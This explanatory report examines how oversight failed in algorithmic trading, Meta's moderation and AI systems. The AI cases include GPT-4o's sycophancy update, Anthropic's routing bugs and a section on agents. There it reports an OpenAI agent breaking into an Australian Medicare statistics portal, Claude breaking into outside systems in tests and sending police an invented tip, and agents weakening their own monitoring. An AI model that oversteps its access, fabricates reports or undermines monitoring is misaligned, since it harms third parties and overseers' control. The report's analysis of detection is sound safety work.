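Two Sigma is a New York investment adviser that uses computer models to forecast prices and choose trades for its clients. According to the SEC's January 2025 announcement, employees had recognised weaknesses in some of these models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In that time an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

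The announcement says only that "employees" knew of the weaknesses, so it is unclear whether any of them could order a fix. It faults the firm for having no written policies to deal with the weaknesses and for failing to supervise the employee. US regulators wrote their guidance on managing model risk for banks, not investment advisers.

In September 2025 the SEC brought civil charges against Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), it alleges that from November 2021 to August 2023 Wu secretly altered at least 14 models so that they largely copied the forecasts of the firm's other models. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed criminal charges the same day, alleging that Wu changed the models after the firm had approved them, tested models on data that misrepresented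 how they would perform, and received about $23 million in pay for one year as a result. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Checking one model at a time might not reveal this kind of change, because a model that copies a good forecast still forecasts well. The harm comes from counting the same forecast twice. Suppose a fund gives equal weight to ten models that are meant to be independent. If one is secretly changed to copy another, the copied forecast gets 20% of the weight instead of 10%, and the fund makes larger bets on it than anyone intended. The SEC similarly alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies. A monitor could look for copying by comparing the models' forecasts.

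The Two Sigma case is only partly a jointly missed failure. Employees had recognised the weaknesses, so the failure was in escalation or in the firm's response to it. The alleged tampering is closer to the definition, since it went on for almost two years. Split oversight also assumes that the technical side is trying to reduce the risk. If the allegations are true, that assumption failed here, because the person who built the models was also corrupting the evidence that others used to check them.

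### Few public cases involve AI

Of recent enforcement cases, the one against Wu is probably the closest to a failure of AI-driven trading, though it concerns a person accused of altering models rather than a model that went wrong by itself. More cases may follow. *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026) reports that US regulators have stepped up enforcement as financial firms adopt AI. In the UK, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA will act on problems it has detected in how more than 200 financial companies use AI.

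The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare, since sudden and costly failures like Knight's and Citigroup's are more likely to become public. Knight, for example, made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks while the price of each moved by over 10%.

### Different failures need different stops

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup, May 2022 | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the failure | Old code on one server | A trader's typing error | Known weaknesses and alleged tampering |
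| Who had a warning | Email recipients, senior staff, technology staff | The trader and two monitoring teams | Employees who had identified the weaknesses |
| Why it did not lead to action sooner | Unread emails, a screen without limits, no guidance on disconnecting | Warnings easy to dismiss, cover by another desk, filtered alerts | No written policy for dealing with the weaknesses |
| From first warning to the end of the problem | A little over two hours | About 14 minutes | More than four years |
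| Cost | Over $460 million | $48 million, plus fines | $165 million repaid, plus $90 million in penalties |

Escalation from person to person was too slow for the first two cases. Citigroup's second monitoring team sent its email about 35 minutes after the orders began to trade. At Knight's average rate of loss, that delay would have cost about $360 million. At Two Sigma, even a quarterly meeting would have been fast enough if someone there had been responsible for fixing the weaknesses.

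Automatic limits suit errors that are both fast and very large. After the incident, Citigroup gave its London desk a hard block of $4 billion on the total value of a basket. The mistaken order was 111 times that size and the intended one about a seventieth of it, so the block would catch such a mistake and rarely interfere with normal trading. An order 50 times too large would still have gone through, because it would have been worth $2.9 billion. A limit on order size would probably not have helped at Two Sigma, where the problem was which forecasts the trades relied on.

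Such limits would work the same way if a machine learning model were placing the orders, since they do not depend on knowing why an order is wrong. But somebody has to keep them up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders. The regulators found that it would have suspended more at 5%. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident.

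## Corrections that never reach the system: content moderation

On social media, people often catch an automated system's mistakes. A user appeals the removal of a post, and a reviewer restores the post. But the correction may apply only to that post, so the system keeps removing others like it.

### How the error outlives the correction

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates posts in roughly three steps:

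1. Software acts on a post. It may be a *classifier*, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, or a *matching bank*, a database of images and videos that reviewers have already judged. The bank stores each image as a *hash*, a string of data computed from the file, and acts on posts that match it.
2. If the user appeals, a reviewer or, increasingly, a language model decides whether to restore the post.
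3. Engineers watch the number of removals and appeals, and the share of appeals that succeed.

The appeal reviewer is the decision-maker, and the engineers are the system monitor. Suppose a hash bank wrongly includes a harmless image that 1,000 users have posted, and the system removes every copy. If 100 users appeal and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 100 posts go back up and 900 stay down. The system will also remove the next copy, because restoring a post does not delete the image's hash from the bank.

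Each reviewer may see the image only once and not know that colleagues are also restoring it. The engineers could find out only by counting appeals for each image. In the totals for a large bank, 100 extra successful appeals would be as easy to miss as the laboratory's change of units was.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers with raised batons beating a figure on the ground, above the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Facebook removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board describes the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts.

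A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank meant for content from criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Meta must have been checking old posts against the bank as well as new uploads. This post had only three views, and nobody had reported it.

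The user appealed and lost. Meta dropped its original reason for removing the cartoon and decided that it broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

Unlike this user, most people who appealed removals of the cartoon succeeded (210 of 215 appeals, or 98%), but the image stayed in the bank. Meta restored the user's post about a month after removing it, and only because the Board had selected the case. It then reversed all the remaining removals and the associated penalties. The total number of removals is not public. Meta checked the figure for the Board but barred the Board from disclosing it because, Meta said, it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

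Meta had an automatic alarm for banked content that users often appealed successfully, and it went off around the time the user's post came down. The alert went to an engineering team, but a month later nobody had looked at the cartoon again. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had alerted the teams responsible for deciding if the cartoon broke the rules, and Meta did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

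Reviewers had therefore judged the cartoon harmless 210 times, but they were ruling on individual posts, not on whether the cartoon belonged in the bank. The engineers had a sign that the bank entry was wrong, but another team was responsible for judging the cartoon. Meta's routine audits also did little to help, because they usually assessed a bank as a whole rather than its individual entries.

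Outsiders had little chance of spotting the problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the Board that Meta publishes little about these banks (CDT, 2022). For example, it was unclear whether the banks include hashes from a database that several technology companies share.

### What threshold would have caught it?

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams use. The breaker pauses a banked item after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is also reasonable. Meta does not give the numbers.

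The table compares three possible rules, assuming that when an image does belong in the bank, reviewers mistakenly grant 10% of appeals, independently of each other.

| Pause the image after | The cartoon | Images that belong in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| One successful appeal | Paused by the sixth appeal | Pauses 65% of those with ten appeals |
| 20 successful appeals | Paused by the 25th appeal | Pauses about 98% of those with 300 appeals |
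| Five successful appeals, if at least half of all appeals succeed | Paused by the tenth appeal | Pauses about one in 600 within the first ten appeals |

The figures for the cartoon hold whatever order the appeals came in, because only five of the 215 failed. A single reviewer mistake can trigger the first rule, and the second rule eventually pauses almost any image that many people post. Requiring a minimum number and a minimum share avoids both problems.

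But Meta's alarm had already gone off, so a better threshold would not have been enough. Crossing the threshold has to trigger an action, such as pausing removals or setting a deadline for another review. Even an immediate pause might have come late, because if the bank searched all the old posts in one pass, most copies of the cartoon could have been removed before anybody appealed. Meta would still have had to find and restore them.

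Meta says its alerts now notify operations teams that can review an image and remove it from the bank. They can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects copies of it from removal. For some established banks, staff pull out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. But no single team runs all the banks, and Meta expects standards to keep varying between them.

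Meta refused to publish error rates for wrongly banked content, arguing that the figures would mislead without context because a later step may correct an earlier error. This happened with the 210 restored posts, but no later step corrected the bank.

A correction can also fail to reach the system because nobody reviews the original report. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram user who reported an AI-generated image of a woman as pornography. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then did the same with the user's appeal. Meta removed the image and added it to a matching bank only after the Oversight Board took the case.

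### A surge that engineers could not explain

In the cartoon case, reviewers could see the error in each post. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers were the first to notice a problem, when misinformation surged through the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. The feed was supposed to show fewer people the posts of accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. Instead, views of these posts rose by as much as 30%, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

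The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022, about five months after first noticing the surge. The bug dated from 2019 but had caused no noticeable trouble until October 2021. While it was active, the feed also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

Even if the fact-checkers had rated every post correctly, they would not have prevented any of this, because the ranking software was not using their ratings properly. They would not normally see how many people a post reached after they rated it. The engineers might have found where a rating stopped having an effect by following one fact-checked post through the software, much as a test patient can expose a silent hospital alert. But the problem came and went, so a test run while it was absent could have found nothing.

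Meta confirmed the bug and said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, along with "small, temporary increases" in its internal metrics. In The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), a Meta spokesman says The Verge "vastly overstated" the bug, which he says had no meaningful long-term impact on problematic content. The internal report, however, called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of News Feed views to potential risks.

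These accounts differ less than they seem to. Half of all views can be exposed to a risk even if fewer than half contain a harmful post, and a surge lasting a few weeks can leave long-term averages almost unchanged. Both sides agree that the bug did not stop Facebook from deleting content that met its threshold for removal.

### Wrongful bans and automated appeals

Appeals can expose errors only if they can reach a different answer from the original decision. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It promised that people would keep "a key role" in critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June, language models were handling about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*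 (Wallace, 2026). For some types of violation, Meta aimed to reach at least 90% by the end of the year.

These models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Training could therefore carry reviewers' corrections back into the system, but it could equally carry back their mistakes, including rulings like the rejection of the Colombian user's appeal.

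Many users say that Meta banned them wrongly and that they could not get a person to review their case. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost an appeal over alleged fraud and received a message that no further review was possible. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent in identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

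Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later and then restored it a second time. It gave copyright as the reason for the second ban, so a separate error may have caused that ban, rather than the first correction failing to last.

Meta says its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catches 10% more violations. It also says older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are evidence about Meta's appeals but not about its newer AI.

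The 13% figure doesn't show whether users are better off, because it leaves out what happens on appeal. If human reviewers wrongly ban 100 accounts, everyone appeals, and a second reviewer corrects 80 of the mistakes, 20 accounts stay banned. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly ban 87 accounts, and all 87 would stay banned if the appeals ran the same model on the same information.

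The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban, similarly says that appeals are not effective if they rerun the same automated process with the same inputs. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, which would at least provide new information, and human review to have priority in borderline cases. It received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many described unexplained bans, and some users said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these experiences anecdotal, and they come from people who chose to write in.

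The Board agreed with the ban. The account had posted pictures of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and Meta had not reviewed these threats promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who had to escalate her complaint twice. The first review removed a different abusive post and left the threats up. Someone without contacts at Meta could not have escalated a complaint this way.

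Nobody outside Meta knows how common wrongful bans are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24.com article based on *Guardian* reporting, says the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. This increase might reflect more takedowns, more people contacting the group, or both. Some of the takedowns may also have been justified.

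Meta has admitted some errors. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of protest, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. Wallace reports that a Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down.

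In Brazil that month, President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts to favour his opponent. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Prosecutors replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This review would correct individual mistakes faster, but only for presidential campaigns, and would not by itself change the software that made the mistakes.

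According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board said existing safeguards should have caught the No Kings error. It also said Meta still publishes no figures that adequately measure how well its enforcement works.

Staff who notice a pattern may struggle to find anyone to report it to. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. Meta denies political bias and points out that users can appeal.

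The Oversight Board made no formal recommendations on account bans in its June decision, which it treated as a pilot, but it may still make some. It opened another ban case and invited public comments in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December. In this case, a human reviewer made the initial judgement, based on a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders.

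### Should a reviewer be able to change the system?

Meta has good reason not to let one reviewer's decision alter a matching bank. A person added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, and the user's appeal was then wrongly rejected. If any successful appeal deleted an entry, one careless ruling could let thousands of copies of a terrorist video back onto Facebook. Successful appeals can also be ambiguous, like clinicians' overrides. A reviewer may restore an image because a particular post uses it in a news report, even though most copies should be removed.

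People could also try to manipulate the process by posting a banned image from many accounts and appealing every time. If reviewers wrongly grant 10% of appeals, about 100 out of 1,000 would succeed. A rule based only on the number of successful appeals would release the image, but one that also required half of all appeals to succeed would not.

That protection is weaker if a language model decides the appeals, because an argument that gets a wrong decision from the model once may work repeatedly and raise the success rate. Constantin reports a different kind of attack on Meta's automated support in May 2026, when hackers used its customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

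These risks are a good reason to require more than one decision to change the bank, but not to ignore 210 successful appeals. By Meta's account, two reviewers were enough to add an image. A group of successful appeals could pause automatic removal and send the image to a specialist team, without giving any appeal reviewer the power to delete the entry. If the appeals turned out to be wrong or coordinated, the team could end the pause.

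The harm from a mistaken pause depends on the content. A few days without automatic removal would probably do little damage if the content is a political cartoon. But even one mistaken pause in 600 may be too many for images of child abuse, so the bank should keep removing copies of these while specialists review the entry under a short deadline.

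## User complaints and system metrics that disagree: AI assistants and agents

When a correction at Meta got lost, the reviewers and engineers worked for the same company. But with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the decision-maker is a user, or a firm that has built the assistant into its own product, and the system monitor usually works for the developer.

### What separates users from developers

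Developers learn less from users than a hospital's safety officer learns from radiologists. A user who gets a poor answer may rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up, and each of these can look like ordinary use in the developer's records. Users can give a poor answer a thumbs-down, but only if they notice the problem, and experiments suggest they often don't.

Privacy limits what the developer can investigate. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude. But an engineer who hears that Claude has become worse at programming may be unable to look at the code that prompted the complaint.

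Even the full conversation would not show whether the user followed the advice or whether the code failed a week later. The user cannot tell whether a bad answer was due to chance, a faulty server, or a version released that morning.

Averages hide more harm when a system has many users. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. A change that harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people a week, but only about ten in a test group of 100,000.

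### An update that users rated highly

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

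Training was part of the cause. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using a mixture of *reward signals*, and high-scoring answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each seemingly beneficial, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

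Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, comparing the responses of a small group of users given the update with those of users who had the old model. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

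Only the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good metrics and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the change then looks like an improvement in the tests. The tests were therefore likely to miss the fault that training had introduced.

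Splitting the results into groups might not have helped here, although it exposed the change of units in the laboratory example. The laboratory monitor could compare the system's outputs with the eventual diagnosis, but here the outcome label was the user's own rating. A user the model encourages to quit a job on impulse may give that answer a thumbs-up, so ratings could rise even in the conversations where the model did the most harm.

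The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose ten of 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about eight of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only eight of their 35 warnings, or 23%, would then point to a real fault. That rate may be too low to justify cancelling every update they dislike, but it would justify delaying those updates for a few days while the testers work out what bothers them and engineers write a test for it.

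OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update prominently, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. Users who suddenly received lavish praise had no easy way of knowing that it came from a change in the model rather than an improvement in their ideas.

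OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would explain the known limitations of small updates. Volunteers would sometimes try a new model early and comment on it directly, which would let them explain what is wrong with an answer, unlike a thumbs-down.

### Three faults at once

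A few months later Anthropic had the opposite problem. In early August 2025 some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse, but test results were normal. Anthropic (2025) says in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it was hard at first to distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent in late August, and an investigation found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

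| Fault | What went wrong | What a user might notice | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, with no obvious sign of a fault | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on some servers made very unlikely text likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or broken code | 25 August to 2 September |
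| Word selection | A software bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word | Poorer answers, but inconsistently | 26 August to at least 5 September |

The dates for the first and third faults come from the company's status notices, as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). The third fault lasted longer for some users. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), engineers found on 12 September that it also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3.

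InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside developers pointed out the challenge of running Claude on three kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does. The three faults affected different models and hardware at different rates, so one user might see stray Thai characters while another got slightly weaker code and a third noticed nothing. To Anthropic's engineers, the reports looked like random deterioration with no single cause. The faults also overlapped, which made it harder to tell whether a repair had worked. After the corrupted output stopped on 2 September, users could still complain about the other two faults.

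The word-selection bug was difficult to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic's safeguards included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a test that checks only whether the finished program works would pass a model that made an error and then corrected it, while a programmer watching the same session would see a slower and clumsier assistant.

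The routing fault also began small, affecting 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If Claude normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test and the wrong servers reduce this to 60%, the overall score would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 1.3 points for a test of 1,000 tasks. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The score would then fall by 3.2 points, which a monitor might notice, but only if the test's requests went through the same routing as users' requests.

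Some users had a much worse experience than these percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some of these users would have met the fault repeatedly.

Users could only guess at the cause, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality. The company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its engineers knew about the increase in online complaints and the routing change on 29 August, but they did not immediately connect that day's jump in complaints to the change.

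Anthropic could have looked for a connection between complaints and servers without reading any conversations if it had recorded which server produced the answer behind each complaint. Suppose users are five times as likely to complain about a misrouted request as about a normal one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, total complaints would rise by only about 3%. But about 39 of every 1,000 complaints would come from the wrong servers, compared with the eight expected if misrouting had no effect on complaints. That difference is about 11 standard deviations.

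The company has since moved towards this kind of investigation. It said it would build tools for tracing users' reports without weakening privacy, develop more sensitive evaluations, and run evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters and switched to a slightly less efficient method of selecting words that avoids the bug.

### A break-in that took 83 days to report

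An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing websites, running code or filling in forms. Its failures may harm someone who is neither its user nor its developer. The user sees a finished task and has no complaint. The developer has *transcripts*, which record each step the agent took, but may have far too many for anyone to read. The person harmed may notice the effect without knowing that an AI caused it.

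In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was tasked with researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords.

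| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The staff confirm that the portal has the weakness | 88 |
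| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

For up to 54 days, both the decision-maker and the system monitor missed the break-in. OpenAI had a record of it among billions of training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company found it while reviewing old runs after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In ordinary use, the person who set the task might have asked where the figures came from. But software often scores the results in training, and a score based only on the final answer would be no lower if the agent had broken in to get it.

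Services Australia ran the server, so it could in principle have detected the break-in. Its staff confirmed the weakness within four days of learning where to look, but they had no reason to look there until September.

OpenAI failed to escalate for the next 29 days. It knew about the break-in while the people who could repair the portal did not. The company says it wanted to wait until it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early findings can be wrong and an agency may get many false alarms, which is some reason to wait. But a short warning would have taken little effort, and an attacker could have used the same weakness until somebody repaired the portal.

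Like Knight Capital's 97 emails, the warning went somewhere that nobody watched continuously. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox meant for such reports. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Bot Mutiny also cites a *Guardian* report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, but this does not establish whether Altman knew about it.

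OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises both for the unauthorised access and for the way the company responded.

### A false tip that no detective read

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. On a page with a police tip form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

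Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police website filtered the message out as spam before it reached detectives. The filter protected the investigation, but it also removed the best chance that an outsider would notice the problem. Even a detective who read the tip might have thought a confused witness had written it. The detective could have known there was no description to match, but not that an AI had written the message. Anthropic had a transcript that showed what had happened, but it was one of a great many.

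Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include running commands on a server through a software flaw and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company says the cases had minimal impact and that it has notified each government agency involved. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how common such actions are.

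### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Most of those cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests. An earlier part of that review shows how hard such a search can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents where Claude had broken into real outside systems.

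The scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter first selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

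Reading a random sample, which can work for doctors' notes, would be nearly useless for failures this rare. Somebody who read a million of the 481 million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the four incidents. Searching for particular signs is far more efficient, but it can miss cases that lack those signs. If Claude is the reviewer, it might also overlook the same problem in a transcript that it overlooked while doing the task.

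All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A reader who believed the instructions would have thought Claude was attacking a practice target, as the test required. Checking only the network settings would have revealed the connection, but not what Claude had done with it. As with the laboratory's change of units, recognising the failure required knowing both that Claude was connected and what it had done.

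*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that Anthropic introduced in response. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These triggers fit the four break-ins better than the false tip, because the model that wrote the tip was supposed to be using the internet. After the later cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case described in the October report.

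Oversight of an agent also depends on its monitoring staying in place, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### What outsiders could notice

In these cases the developers mostly searched their own records, but outsiders can sometimes help. Rijo notes that the operator of one affected website, the link-shortening service da.gd, contacted Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

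A website's operator has evidence that neither the user nor the developer normally sees, such as unusual traffic, strange files on a server or a form that makes no sense. Suppose the user and developer together miss 40% of incidents. Even if affected outsiders notice only one incident in five, and their misses are independent of the user's and developer's, the share that everyone misses falls to 32%.

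The gain would be smaller for intrusions that outsiders are unlikely to notice. Most websites also constantly receive automated visits and spam, so their operators have little reason to investigate one odd message. An operator who did suspect an AI agent might not know which company ran it or where to complain.

Developers could make this easier by labeling each of their agents' web requests with the company and the run. An operator could then quote the label in a complaint, and the developer could use it to find the right transcript without searching millions. Software outside the agent's control would have to add the label, so that an agent trying to get around a restriction could not leave it off.

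Labels could make tests less informative about how agents behave on ordinary sites, because websites might block labelled agents or treat them differently. A label would also have helped the Philadelphia police only if somebody had looked at the spam. Even without a label, an operator who reports the time and the page gives the developer something specific to search for. Both were available for the false tip, since the form was on a particular page and the police had a dated copy of the message.

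## How carefully each party checks when the other exists

Multiplying two people's miss rates, or counting outsiders as a further check, assumes that everyone checks as carefully as they would alone. Psychologists have described two habits that could undermine this assumption. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output too readily instead of looking for independent evidence, and it can affect a doctor who works with only an AI system. *Social loafing* is working less hard on a task when other people, such as a system monitor, share it. It may also occur when someone works only with a machine, if they treat the machine as a colleague.

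A second overseer adds protection only if they catch more faults than the first one stops catching once the second is there. Few experiments measure this directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of one person checking a machine's work or of two checkers doing the same job.

### Checking that finds nothing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others its code had a *silent defect*, meaning it broke one written requirement but passed the automated tests that participants had to run. In the remaining two the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

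Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

| How far participants got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Added a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
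| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not. Programming skill helped people think of tests that would reveal such errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

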